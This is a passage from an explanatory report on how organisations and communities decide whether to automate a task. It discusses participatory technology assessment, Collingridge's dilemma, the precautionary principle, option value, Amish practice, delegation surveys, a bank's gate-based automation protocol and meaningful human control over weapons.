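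These panels could reject a technology on moral grounds, which the OTA had not considered in its polygraph study. In 1992 a panel on genetic manipulation in animal breeding found it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets, but accepted the same methods for developing a cancer treatment. Sclove reports that the panel's conclusions influenced later legislation. The Co-Intelligence Institute credits the conferences with a ban on using gene tests in hiring and insurance, though not on gene testing in general. This ban is the closest Danish parallel to a decision about AI, because an employer who tests applicants' genes is trying to predict what will happen to each of them, much as a court does with a reoffending score.

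But the panels only advised. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament and concluded that public participation should support elected bodies' own assessment of technology, not replace it. Parliament did sometimes reject a technology, as in 1989, when it decided against irradiating any food except dry spices, the same year as a conference on the practice. The panel that considered genetically modified food in 1999 saw few or no direct advantages in it at the time, but asked for very strict regulation instead of a ban, according to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020). The government dissolved the Board in 2011, and a private foundation carried on its work.

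Constructive technology assessment, which developed in the Netherlands from the 1980s, brings outsiders in while engineers are still designing the product. *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (Schot, 2001) describes a project on meat substitutes in which consumer and environmental groups met with companies and researchers. The discussions showed that the developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and the developers changed their research in response.

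Constructive technology assessment can improve a product but is poorly suited to deciding against having it. In the encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*, Schot treats public resistance as "an opportunity to optimize the design". Among Schot's cases, the expansion of Rotterdam's harbour comes closest to an exception. In 1996 the Dutch cabinet set aside a year to debate whether the port needed more land, and proposals ranged from 2,000 hectares to none. The organisers concluded that participants generally agreed the port would be short of about 1,000 hectares by 2018. Campaign groups disagreed, arguing that harbour companies used their land inefficiently because expanding cost them less than cleaning up polluted sites.

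The government decided to build. Many senior officials and industry representatives had kept their comments until the open discussions were over, and 71% of the participants surveyed said that citizens had little influence on the outcome. The debate improved the plan by adding studies of whether some polluting activities could move out of the harbour. But participants could only argue for building nothing, because they had no power to choose it. A welfare office that consulted applicants this way about a fraud model would probably make the model fairer rather than decide to do without one.

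### Hard to foresee early, hard to change late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why early assessment so often fails. While a technology is new and easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts one of his examples, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but too much else depended on cars for them to be easily changed.

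*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that later experience refutes the extreme reading of the dilemma, which holds that control is impossible. Regulators have done well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine that emits pollutants chemists already understand. They have found it harder when the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, or when its capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. A fraud model presents both kinds of problem. An office knows from experience elsewhere to look for wrongful flags and uneven error rates, but it will find it harder to predict whether caseworkers will stop reading applicants' letters once a label appears at the top of the file.

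Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem and recommended choosing options that are easy to correct. He meant options where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and undoing it costs little. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list the features he thought made a technology hard to correct, such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. On this view, an office should prefer a model that covers one district on a one-year contract to a national system that replaces caseworkers everywhere. Caseworkers in the other districts would still choose the files.

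His advice therefore usually supports automating a task on a small scale and in a way that can be reversed, as when an office can repay a benefit that it wrongly withheld. It supports refusing to automate when no correctable version exists. For example, an army can't correct an autonomous weapon's choice of target after the weapon has killed someone.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system itself, without predicting what will go wrong. This seems right for many of an office's decisions, since the office can check the length of a contract and count the staff who could take the work back. But Croy is right that this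 does not tell the office how much to spend on keeping those staff, which depends on how serious the mistakes are likely to be. Croy makes the more modest proposal that developers should always keep some correctable options among those they pursue.

Correcting a mistake also requires someone with the authority to do it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, points out that an advisory panel does not provide that authority if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

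### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, addresses whether to go ahead at all when the harms are uncertain. Its weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Few people dispute this, partly because it requires so little. An office can use it to justify refusing a model on incomplete evidence, but it provides no criterion for when to refuse.

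The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until those who propose it show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, comes close to this by placing the burden of proof on the proponent. A procedure built on the strong form would often result in a decision not to automate, because few vendors could prove that a fraud-detection model will never harm anyone.

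The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the principle cannot guide anyone, because it also forbids inaction. If an office rejects the model, its caseworkers will go on investigating innocent people and missing fraud. That also risks harm, and nobody has proved that the caseworkers are safe, so the principle rules out both options. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than those of existing arrangements.

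Defenders reply by limiting the cases in which the principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would use it only when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the safe option, and face a risky option that could lead to an outcome they could not accept. Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, adds a consistency test, under which no one may justify a precaution with a version of the principle that would also prohibit it. If a faint possibility of harm is enough to stop the model, a faint possibility of harm from stopping it counts too, and the office needs a stricter standard of evidence for both.

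These replies remove the contradiction from the principle, but they also make it apply less often. A machine with authority to launch nuclear weapons would plausibly meet Gardiner's conditions, but a fraud model probably would not, since an office can estimate the model's error rates and undo many of its mistakes. Sunstein himself accepts a special precaution against catastrophe, so the two sides disagree less about the gravest cases than they seem to. For ordinary office work, the principle mostly helps an office decide who has to produce the evidence.

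### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards, when people would later learn more about its value. A decision-maker who develops now loses the chance to use that later knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss should count against developing, even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

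The same reasoning applies to a benefit office considering a model. Suppose the model has a 0.6 probability of turning out well, for a gain of 10, and a 0.4 probability of turning out badly, for a loss of 12. If the office waits a year, it will find out which is true. A good model would then be worth only 8, because the office would have gone a year without it. A bad model would cause no loss, because the office would never install it.

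| Situation | Value of automating now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| The office cannot reverse a bad result, and waiting reveals the truth | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 |
| The office can reverse a bad result for a total loss of 3, and waiting reveals the truth | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 |
| The office cannot reverse a bad result, and waiting reveals nothing | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12 = 0 |

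In the first situation, automating now has a positive value, so an office that asked only whether the model was worth having would buy it. But waiting is worth 3.6 more. Waiting avoids an average loss of 4.8 from a bad model and gives up only 1.2 on average, because a good model brings in 2 less if the office waits.

In the second situation the two choices are equal, so with these numbers the decision depends on the loss from reversal. The office should automate now if switching the model off and repairing the damage would mean a total loss of less than 3, and wait if the loss would be more than 3. This comparison quantifies Collingridge's advice, since anything that reduces the loss from undoing a mistake also weakens the case for waiting. The loss has to include the harm to applicants before anyone noticed the problem, as well as the burden of going back to the old procedure. It may also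 grow each year as caseworkers lose the skill to take over again.

In the third situation, the office learns nothing during the year and then faces the same gamble with a smaller possible gain, so it would have done better to automate at the start. If the office only might learn the truth by waiting a year, waiting is worth 4.8 times the probability that it does, which is better than automating now when that probability is above one in four. An office that proposes to wait should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and from whom.

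The benefit office may have to find out for itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, includes a limited pilot as a third choice between waiting and full deployment. A company that pays for a pilot learns something about its own organisation that it would not learn by waiting. If a pilot cost the benefit office 1 and revealed the truth within the year, it would be worth 3.8, far better than either choice in the bottom row of the table. Amsterdam gained this kind of knowledge from its pilot of Smart Check. However, such a pilot also harms the applicants whom the model wrongly flags, and they do not get to decide whether the knowledge is worth it.

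The calculation leaves out other things too:

- It adds up gains and losses as though one person received both, although the office may get the savings while applicants suffer the errors.
- It assumes that the office knows the probabilities, which Collingridge thought impossible for a new technology.
- It ignores what rivals might do during the year.
- It has no place for a refusal in principle, which does not depend on how well the model works.

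This kind of reasoning can only support an answer of "not yet", and the office must be able to act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who warn that a delay counts as an option only if there is a meaningful later decision about whether to use it. An office that postpones a model without setting a condition for reopening the decision does not have an option in this sense.

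### How Amish communities decide

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have made collective decisions about technology for about a century. Jameson Wetmore of Arizona State University studied how they do it in *Amish Technology* (2007), which is summarised by Peaceful Societies, a website at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. Until the early twentieth century, many rural Amish used much the same tools as their neighbours. When cars, electricity and household appliances spread, they began to discuss each one in church council meetings.

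Much of the trial takes place outside the community. *We're becoming a bit more Amish*, an article from the science policy centre CSPO, says that the Amish "basically use us as an experiment", watching what a technology does to a society that adopts it. This is the favourable case in the option-value example, since the Amish learn a good deal by waiting while others take the risk. Not everyone can use this approach, because somebody has to go first. It also works better for a device whose effects outsiders can see than for software inside an office.

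The council judges a device mainly by its effect on the community, not by how well it performs. A car is faster than a buggy, but Wetmore describes Amish who worry that cars let people show off and make it easy for the young to leave for town. So they forbid owning cars, yet often accept a ride to the shops from a neighbour or take a bus to visit relatives, according to Beside's *How to Navigate New Tech Like the Amish*. Some put telephones in booths near the road, so that a business can make calls without the phone interrupting family life. In both cases they allow some uses of a machine but not others, as an office does when it lets a model check addresses but not choose whom to investigate.

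A decision becomes a rule for everyone in the church district, and the community can revise it. Many churches have more recently accepted gas grills, LED lights on buggies and battery-powered hand tools, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*. The community can therefore reject a technology on principle, reject it for now, or allow some uses. The rule against owning cars has lasted for generations, even though cars have improved enormously.

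Enforcement is easier when the permitted technology can't do what the rule forbids. Amish carpentry shops run their machines on compressed air from diesel engines, and one minister told Wetmore that nobody had yet worked out how to run a television that way. Some districts later allowed inverters, which turn an engine's power into ordinary electricity for devices such as adding machines. The same electricity could power a television or a computer, so those districts now rely more on members' restraint. Limits on mobile phones are even harder to enforce, because a person can hide one in a pocket and use it at home. An employer who forbids staff to use a chatbot for certain decisions has much the same problem, but lacks a congregation of neighbours who share the reasons for the rule.

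## How do scoring and gate procedures reach a verdict on a single task?

An Amish church council can discuss each new device at length because it considers few devices and its members largely agree on what to protect. A bank or ministry has thousands of tasks to consider and staff who disagree about what matters, so some researchers have tried to turn the decision into a calculation. In a scoring procedure, someone rates a task on several criteria and adds up the ratings, so a good rating can make up for a bad one. In a gate procedure, the task must pass every criterion. The Santander protocol uses gates and then a weighted total. Earlier work mostly measured only how much of a task people were willing to hand over.

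### What people are willing to hand over

Lubars and Tan started from four factors that they expected to explain why people delegate a task to AI:

- **Motivation:** whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it and thinks it valuable.
- **Difficulty:** how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes, and how confident the person is that a human can do it.
- **Risk:** how likely failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether someone would have to answer for it.
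- **Trust:** whether the person believes that the AI can do the task and will act in their interests, and whether they would need it to explain itself.

Each respondent in the 2019 survey rated one task on statements about these factors and then chose an arrangement on a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI only). Half of them imagined doing the task themselves. The others imagined asking someone else to do it, such as asking a doctor to diagnose cancer, and skipped the questions about motivation. Nearly half of the tasks had average scores between 2 and 2.5, where 2 means that a person leads and the AI assists.

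Trust predicted the choices best. Belief in the machine's ability correlated with willingness to delegate at 0.52 among people who imagined doing the task themselves and at 0.59 among the others (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People were less willing to delegate tasks that require social skills or creativity. Risk and motivation did not correlate with the choices to a statistically significant degree after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran.

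Motivation still seemed to matter for particular tasks. Respondents trusted a machine almost as much to read bedtime stories to their child as to schedule a business meeting, and they thought a failure with the stories would matter less. Yet the stories averaged 1.8 on the delegation scale and the meeting 3.0, probably because people like reading to their children. Each of these averages comes from only five people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, was 0.06 for one half of the survey and 0.17 for the other.

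If people hold tasks back mainly because they doubt the machine's ability, most of their refusals are temporary. AI has improved greatly since 2019, and people still hold many tasks back. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work tasks, nine tasks each. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. They refused most often for mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% of answers were "none". Trust still strongly predicted how much automation respondents wanted, with each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, associated with about half a point more automation. All the respondents had used AI and most had a positive view of it, so the wider public may be more reluctant.

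### What workers want for their own tasks

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and each worker rated only tasks they knew from their own job. The researchers also introduced a Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person contributes:

- H1: the AI handles the task on its own.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input to do the task best.
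- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5% of the tasks.

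The survey asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues treat the choices on this scale as wishes. A worker who answered H4 may have wanted to keep the task or may have thought that the AI would do it badly. The finding therefore mixes preferences with forecasts, and an organisation can't use it to tell how much of the resistance would remain if the AI improved.

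The separate question about wanting automation avoids this problem, because workers answered it on the assumption that AI could do the task completely. Their answers correlated at only 0.17 with the experts' ratings of what AI could do. A company that automated whatever AI can do would therefore choose quite different tasks from one that automated what its workers want to give up. Shao and colleagues put tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep in a "red light" zone and advise caution there. The experts were rating the AI of early 2025, so this zone has probably grown since.

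Workers are more willing to automate tasks they find pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026), 202 workers rated 171 familiar tasks on five statements, including "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task scored one standard deviation higher for meaninglessness, workers' wish to automate it rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and they thought it needed less human involvement. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used patents to judge which of the same tasks AI is most likely to affect, and reports that these tended to be ones workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom.

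Workers found processing loan applications among the most meaningless tasks. Ghia and colleagues caution that such tasks may still serve compliance or accountability, and this one matters to a family waiting for a mortgage. Workers' preferences are good evidence of how automation would affect workers, but they leave out the views of the people the work serves. They also can't settle whether to automate a task, because none of these surveys specifies who decides, or what happens when workers want to keep a task and the finance director wants to automate it.

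### Five gates and a weighted total

The protocol of Rodríguez Arias and colleagues produces a decision. An analyst fills in a form about the task, and the formulas below use 29 of its 40 fields. Each component of a risk score ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values generally mean more risk. The task goes through the gates in order, and the first gate it fails determines the outcome.

| Gate | Score | The task fails at | Outcome of failure |
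|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | (current cost − cost with AI) ÷ current cost | below 15% | preserve |
| 2. Tacit knowledge | 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality | 0.70 or more | preserve |
| 3. Resilience | 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation | 0.70 or more | preserve |
| 4. Regulatory exposure | 0.4 × consequentiality + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × reversal cost | 0.70 or more | hybrid |
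| 5. Social capital | 0.35 × relationship + 0.35 × legitimacy + 0.30 × labour | 0.70 or more | augment |
| Composite | 0.30 × knowledge + 0.25 × resilience + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × social capital | 0.60 or more | hybrid |

**Net benefit.** This gate spares the bank a risk analysis when automation would save little. If a case costs €10 now and would cost €9 with AI, the saving is 10% and the task stays with people. The bank may count other benefits, such as better quality, if it names and quantifies them and lets auditors check the figures.

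**Tacit knowledge** is judgement that people acquire through experience and cannot fully write down. Codifiability is higher when a task is well documented, has few exceptions and needs little expert judgement. Irreversibility depends on how long it takes to train someone and whether only a few people have the knowledge. Criticality depends on how much damage errors do. A role that needs five years' experience and a lot of judgement, and where errors have a high impact, scores 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.56 and passes.

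**Resilience** concerns what happens when the AI fails. The recovery part is high if there is no manual fallback and the bank can tolerate little downtime. The adversarial part covers new kinds of threat and how often cases go to a person. Correlation counts the automated systems that depend on the task and reaches its maximum at five systems.

**Regulatory exposure** combines how much the decision affects customers, how closely regulators watch it, and how much it would cost to bring people back. A British loan-approval role that must by law have a human in the loop scores 0.85. It becomes "hybrid", meaning the AI does the work and a person supervises.

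**Social capital** is the trust that customers and staff place in the bank. An adviser whom customers meet in a branch and expect to be human scores 0.90. The outcome is "augment", which means the AI assists and the adviser decides.

The composite score catches tasks that nearly fail several gates. A task that scored 0.65 on all four risks would pass each gate, but its weighted average of 0.65 would then make it hybrid.

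Rodríguez Arias and colleagues illustrate the method with four invented but typical pieces of internal work, which they call roles, although each is closer to a task.

| | Invoice entry | Incident triage | Manager coaching | Architecture review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tacit knowledge | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.80** |
| Resilience | 0.23 | **0.82** | 0.32 | not scored |
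| Regulatory exposure | 0.07 | not scored | 0.07 | not scored |
| Social capital | 0.13 | not scored | **0.83** | not scored |
| Composite | 0.10 | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| Outcome | automate | preserve | augment | preserve |

Only invoice entry reaches the composite score, which is 0.30 × 0.00 + 0.25 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13 = 0.098, or 0.10 rounded. Incident triage, which means deciding what to do first when the bank's live systems break, fails on resilience because it has no manual fallback, the bank can tolerate only an hour without it, and five automated systems depend on it. Senior architects' reviews of major software designs fail on tacit knowledge because 80% of cases are exceptions and only a handful of people have the ten years of background the work requires.

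Manager coaching shows why the gates matter. The weighted total of its four risk scores is only 0.25, so a procedure that used that total alone would easily approve it for automation. The gate prevents this because low scores for knowledge and regulation can't offset the fact that managers expect to talk to a person.

### Which failures keep a person deciding

The protocol can rule out automation at four of its five gates, because "preserve" and "augment" both leave the deciding step with people. A failure on regulatory exposure leads to "hybrid", so it never rules out automation. A failure on the composite never rules it out either.

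The order of the gates makes this more serious. Suppose the branch adviser also approves loans and scores 0.85 on regulatory exposure. The task would fail at gate 4 and become hybrid before anyone scored social capital. If regulators took less interest in the adviser's work, the task would pass gate 4, fail gate 5 and become augment, with the adviser still deciding. Stricter regulation would therefore leave the adviser with less control, although the prescribed response to a hybrid outcome includes splitting the role, which might preserve the conversation with the customer. An organisation using the protocol could fix this by scoring every gate and applying the outcome that keeps the most human control.

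A task can be labeled "preserve" because the business case for automating it is poor or because automating it would cause a loss of expert knowledge. The audit record shows which gate decided the outcome, but a manager who sees only a list of preserved tasks can't tell which reason applied.

No gate tests whether a person ought to do the task, so the protocol has no direct way to express a refusal in principle. Its refusals can still be hard to overturn, because neither the knowledge gate nor the resilience gate takes the AI's performance into account. Incident triage would score 0.82 even if the AI triaged every incident perfectly. The bank could lower that score by changing its own arrangements. By the formula, creating a manual fallback would subtract about 0.10, and cutting the dependent systems from five to four would subtract another 0.06. Incident triage would then score 0.66 and pass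 the resilience gate, with no change in the AI.

### Projecting the scores forward

The bank can use the protocol's yearly risk-score projections to set a review date for a decision to automate as well as for a refusal. Knowledge risk rises by 0.03 a year and regulatory risk by 0.05, while social-capital risk stays the same. A task that scores 0.62 on regulatory risk passes today but would reach 0.77 in three years, so the bank may automate it only on condition that it reviews the decision then.

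For incident triage, resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year, which lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.82 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.72 after five years. That is still above 0.70, so the refusal stands for the whole period. The other two refusals stand by wider margins, since architecture review rises to 0.95 and manager coaching stays at 0.83.

These projections fit poorly with the rest of the method. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues expect resilience risk to fall partly because AI will become more reliable, but the form does not record reliability. An analyst who rescored incident triage in 2031 with the same fallback, downtime and dependent systems would get 0.82 again, not the projected 0.72. They expect knowledge risk to rise because people lose skill as AI takes over routine cases, but that should not happen if the bank has just decided to keep the task with people. The software that applies the protocol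 does not yet include the projections. For now, they are best read as a reminder to set a review date, which is simpler than the option-value calculation but does not put a value on what the bank would learn by waiting.

### When safe decisions add up

A bank could automate five tasks one at a time, each safely, and find that nobody can run the whole process by hand any more. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call this accumulation automation debt. They measure it as the share of a process's working time that goes to tasks marked "automate":

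automation debt = minutes in automated tasks ÷ minutes in all tasks

A debt of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless regulation requires a human at one of the remaining steps. In one example, a loan application goes through five steps of equal length. If the bank automates all five, the debt is 1.00 and the warning appears. If it makes underwriting hybrid because consumer-credit rules require a human there, the debt is 0.80 and no warning appears.

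The idea is useful because a procedure that assesses tasks one at a time would miss the problem. But the measure is too generous because it counts only tasks marked "automate". A process in which AI carried out all five steps under supervision would have a debt of zero. The exception also depends on whether the law requires a supervisor, not on whether anyone could take over. A bank that chose to keep a skilled underwriter would get a warning at 0.80, but a bank whose legally required supervisor approved everything without reading it would not.

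### How easily the answer changes

The weights and thresholds came from discussions inside Santander's AI laboratory in early 2026. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say these values are a choice, not official Santander Group policy. They argue that the exact values matter little when a task clearly fails one gate. The 0.70 threshold would have to rise by at least 14% to change any of the three refusals in their examples.

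They concede that verdicts from the composite are more sensitive. They say they calibrated its 0.60 threshold against the four examples. But three of those tasks never reach the composite and the fourth scores 0.10, so almost any threshold would have given the same four outcomes.

The reply about the gates also leaves out the ratings that an analyst enters. Architecture review scores 0.80 on tacit knowledge, and several inputs to that score are judgements on short scales. A second analyst could reasonably rate the need for expert judgement one point lower, the documentation one point better, and the impact of errors "high" instead of "critical". The formula would then give a score of about 0.68, and the task would pass the gate.

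Nobody has yet measured how often two analysts would differ in this way. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a study with two raters. They keep language models out of the scoring so that the same answers on the form always give the same verdict, but two people may still fill in the form differently.

Related research suggests that raters could differ widely. The experts in Shao and colleagues' study reached an alpha of only 0.54 on what AI could do and 0.51 on how much human involvement it needed, even after extra reviews of tasks they had disagreed on. AI raters are more consistent with themselves but not necessarily with one another. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) had two AI models rate how far AI agents could take over 18,796 tasks. Their agreement was fairly high, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet one model's ratings gave a headline share of 51.4% and the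 other's gave 35.3%. Ledingham and colleagues cite a worse case, in which Yin and others gave three models identical instructions and the models' average estimates differed by a factor of 3.6.

An organisation can reduce this problem by having two people score each task independently and discuss any difference that would change the outcome. Errors in the form itself are harder to fix. One field records whether the role currently detects new kinds of threat, and a "yes" lowers the resilience risk by about 0.17. This looks backwards, because a bank should worry more about automating a role whose staff catch new threats. If this is an error, it is larger than the 0.12 margin by which incident triage failed.

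A retrospective study could show whether the preserved tasks were the ones that would have gone wrong if automated. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have begun one using past automation decisions but have no results yet. They say convincing evidence would require data from several institutions over at least five years. Until such evidence exists, the protocol can show how a verdict followed from the bank's assumptions, but not whether those assumptions were right.

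A manager who wants to automate a task could exploit all this by adjusting the settings until the task passes. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues raise this danger themselves and offer three safeguards:

- The bank audits every change against the original settings.
- Each change to a weight or threshold has a date, a version number and the signature of whoever approved it.
- The validation study should eventually show which settings match real outcomes.

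The first two would make it hard to raise a threshold quietly, but they would do less to stop a manager who left the settings alone and asked for more generous ratings. The third depends on results that do not exist. A better protection might be to have someone with no stake in the savings fill in the form.

### Risks to the firm and risks to other people

All four risks in the protocol are risks to the organisation. Wrongly refusing a customer a loan affects the score if a regulator might object or the bank's reputation might suffer. The regulatory formula multiplies part of its score by a country factor, which is 1.2 in Spain and 0.8 in Chile. With all other answers the same, the British loan-approval role would score 0.88 in Spain and 0.74 in Chile, although a wrongful refusal harms an applicant equally in either country.

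The gap is wider outside banking. Suppose a Spanish welfare office used the formula for decisions to stop benefits. The decisions affect people directly and use sensitive data, three bodies audit them, and restoring human oversight would cost €500,000. If the law did not require a human and nobody had yet faced sanctions, regulatory exposure would be 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. The task would pass easily, partly because the formula gives extra weight to credit decisions but none to the loss of income a person needs for rent.

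Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that their settings suit only financial services and that public administration needs its own. That is a fair answer about the numbers, but with new settings the procedure would still consider four risks to the office and have no gate for harm to the claimant.

A bank could defend the omission by arguing that legislators decide what customers are owed, and that its managers are more likely to use a procedure that protects the bank. That defence is reasonable where the law already protects customers well. It is much weaker for a public authority, whose purpose is to serve the people it decides about. Canada's federal government, for example, directly scores an automated system's effects on people's rights and health.

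## What does meaningful human control require, and when does it rule a machine out?

Campaigners first demanded meaningful human control for weapons, and researchers have since applied the idea to cars and AI agents. It seems to offer a test of whether a person ought to do a task, which the Santander protocol lacks, but a machine that acts without consulting anyone can pass the best-developed version of that test.

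### A demand about weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a study of British policy on autonomous weapons by the British campaign group Article 36. A minister had assured parliament that people would always control the operation of weapons. Article 36 replied that this assurance meant very little, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, even if the weapon then finds and attacks targets by itself. The Ministry of Defence had also concluded in 2011 that an unmanned aircraft could legally fire based on its own sensors if its software properly applied the laws of war.

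Article 36 therefore asked for control over each individual attack, which it thought required at least the following:

- **Information:** the people responsible know enough about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects of the weapon.
- **Action:** a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

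Requiring a positive act would mean that a person had to perform one step of every attack, however good the machine became. Article 36 accepted that a single attack might include several targets, but argued that control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed fresh thought.

By 2014 "meaningful human control" had become a central theme of talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without such control. Governments could support the phrase without agreeing on its meaning, which probably helped it to spread.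 Liu and Xu report in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that it still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

### Tracking and tracing

Many later researchers start from the definition that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The two philosophers argue that a person's presence is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

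Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. The process that led to the action must be able to respond to reasons and must be the person's own. For example, a man with agoraphobia may see that somebody in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts, so he is not responsible in the usual way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and they ask whether the whole process meets two conditions.

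**Tracking** means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant facts or human reasons changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Applied to a strike, it requires that:

- if children were at the target, the system would register them;
- if no children were there, it would not register any;
- if the commander's reasons for attacking changed, the system would change what it did.

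A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and classified new photographs without error. It relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A fraud model that flags the right people because of their postcode has the same defect.

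**Tracing** means that responsibility for the outcome leads back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and is in a position to answer for it. That person need not be at the controls. A drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot whose automatic systems leave no way to avoid a collision may be responsible for not having checked them earlier. If the pilot could not have checked them, the designers may be responsible. The condition is meant to close the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

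The definition does not specify whose reasons a system should track, so they may be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's. The reasons also do not have to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals.

### A drone that asks and a gun that does not

In one invented example, a drone searches a town for military vehicles, and its operator must approve each strike. She sees a small still image with a label and has ten seconds to decide, 40 times an hour. Nobody has told her how often the labels are wrong. In another invented example, a gun on a warship fires without human approval at anything that approaches with the speed and path of a missile. The captain has tested it, knows what sets it off, and switches it on only when the sea and sky around the ship are otherwise empty.

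The drone has a person in the loop and the gun does not, because the drone does not fire when its operator is away, while the gun still fires without the captain.

We can test tracking by changing a fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the system responds as it should. If children climbed into the vehicle, the still image might not show them, and the operator would probably approve the strike as before, so the drone and its operator together fail the condition. If a helicopter approached the ship, it would be too slow to set off the gun, and if the captain learned that friendly jets were on their way, she would turn the gun off. The gun therefore meets the condition, at least in that stretch of sea.

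Tracing gives the same results. The captain understands the gun and chose where to use it, so she can answer for what it hits. The drone's operator cannot fairly be held responsible for a label she had no way to check. Responsibility might lead back to the commander who imposed the ten-second limit, as it leads back to the driver's decision to drink. But if the commander relied on the manufacturer's assurances, and the manufacturer never knew how little time operators would have, then nobody understood the whole arrangement, and the drone fails this condition too.

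The gun has an easy job and the drone has a hard one, and the verdicts would change with the circumstances. The drone could pass if its operator had live video, ten minutes to decide and real authority to refuse, and the gun could fail in a busy strait. In those circumstances the drone would still require its operator's approval and the gun still would not, so the approval step does not determine whether a weapon passes.

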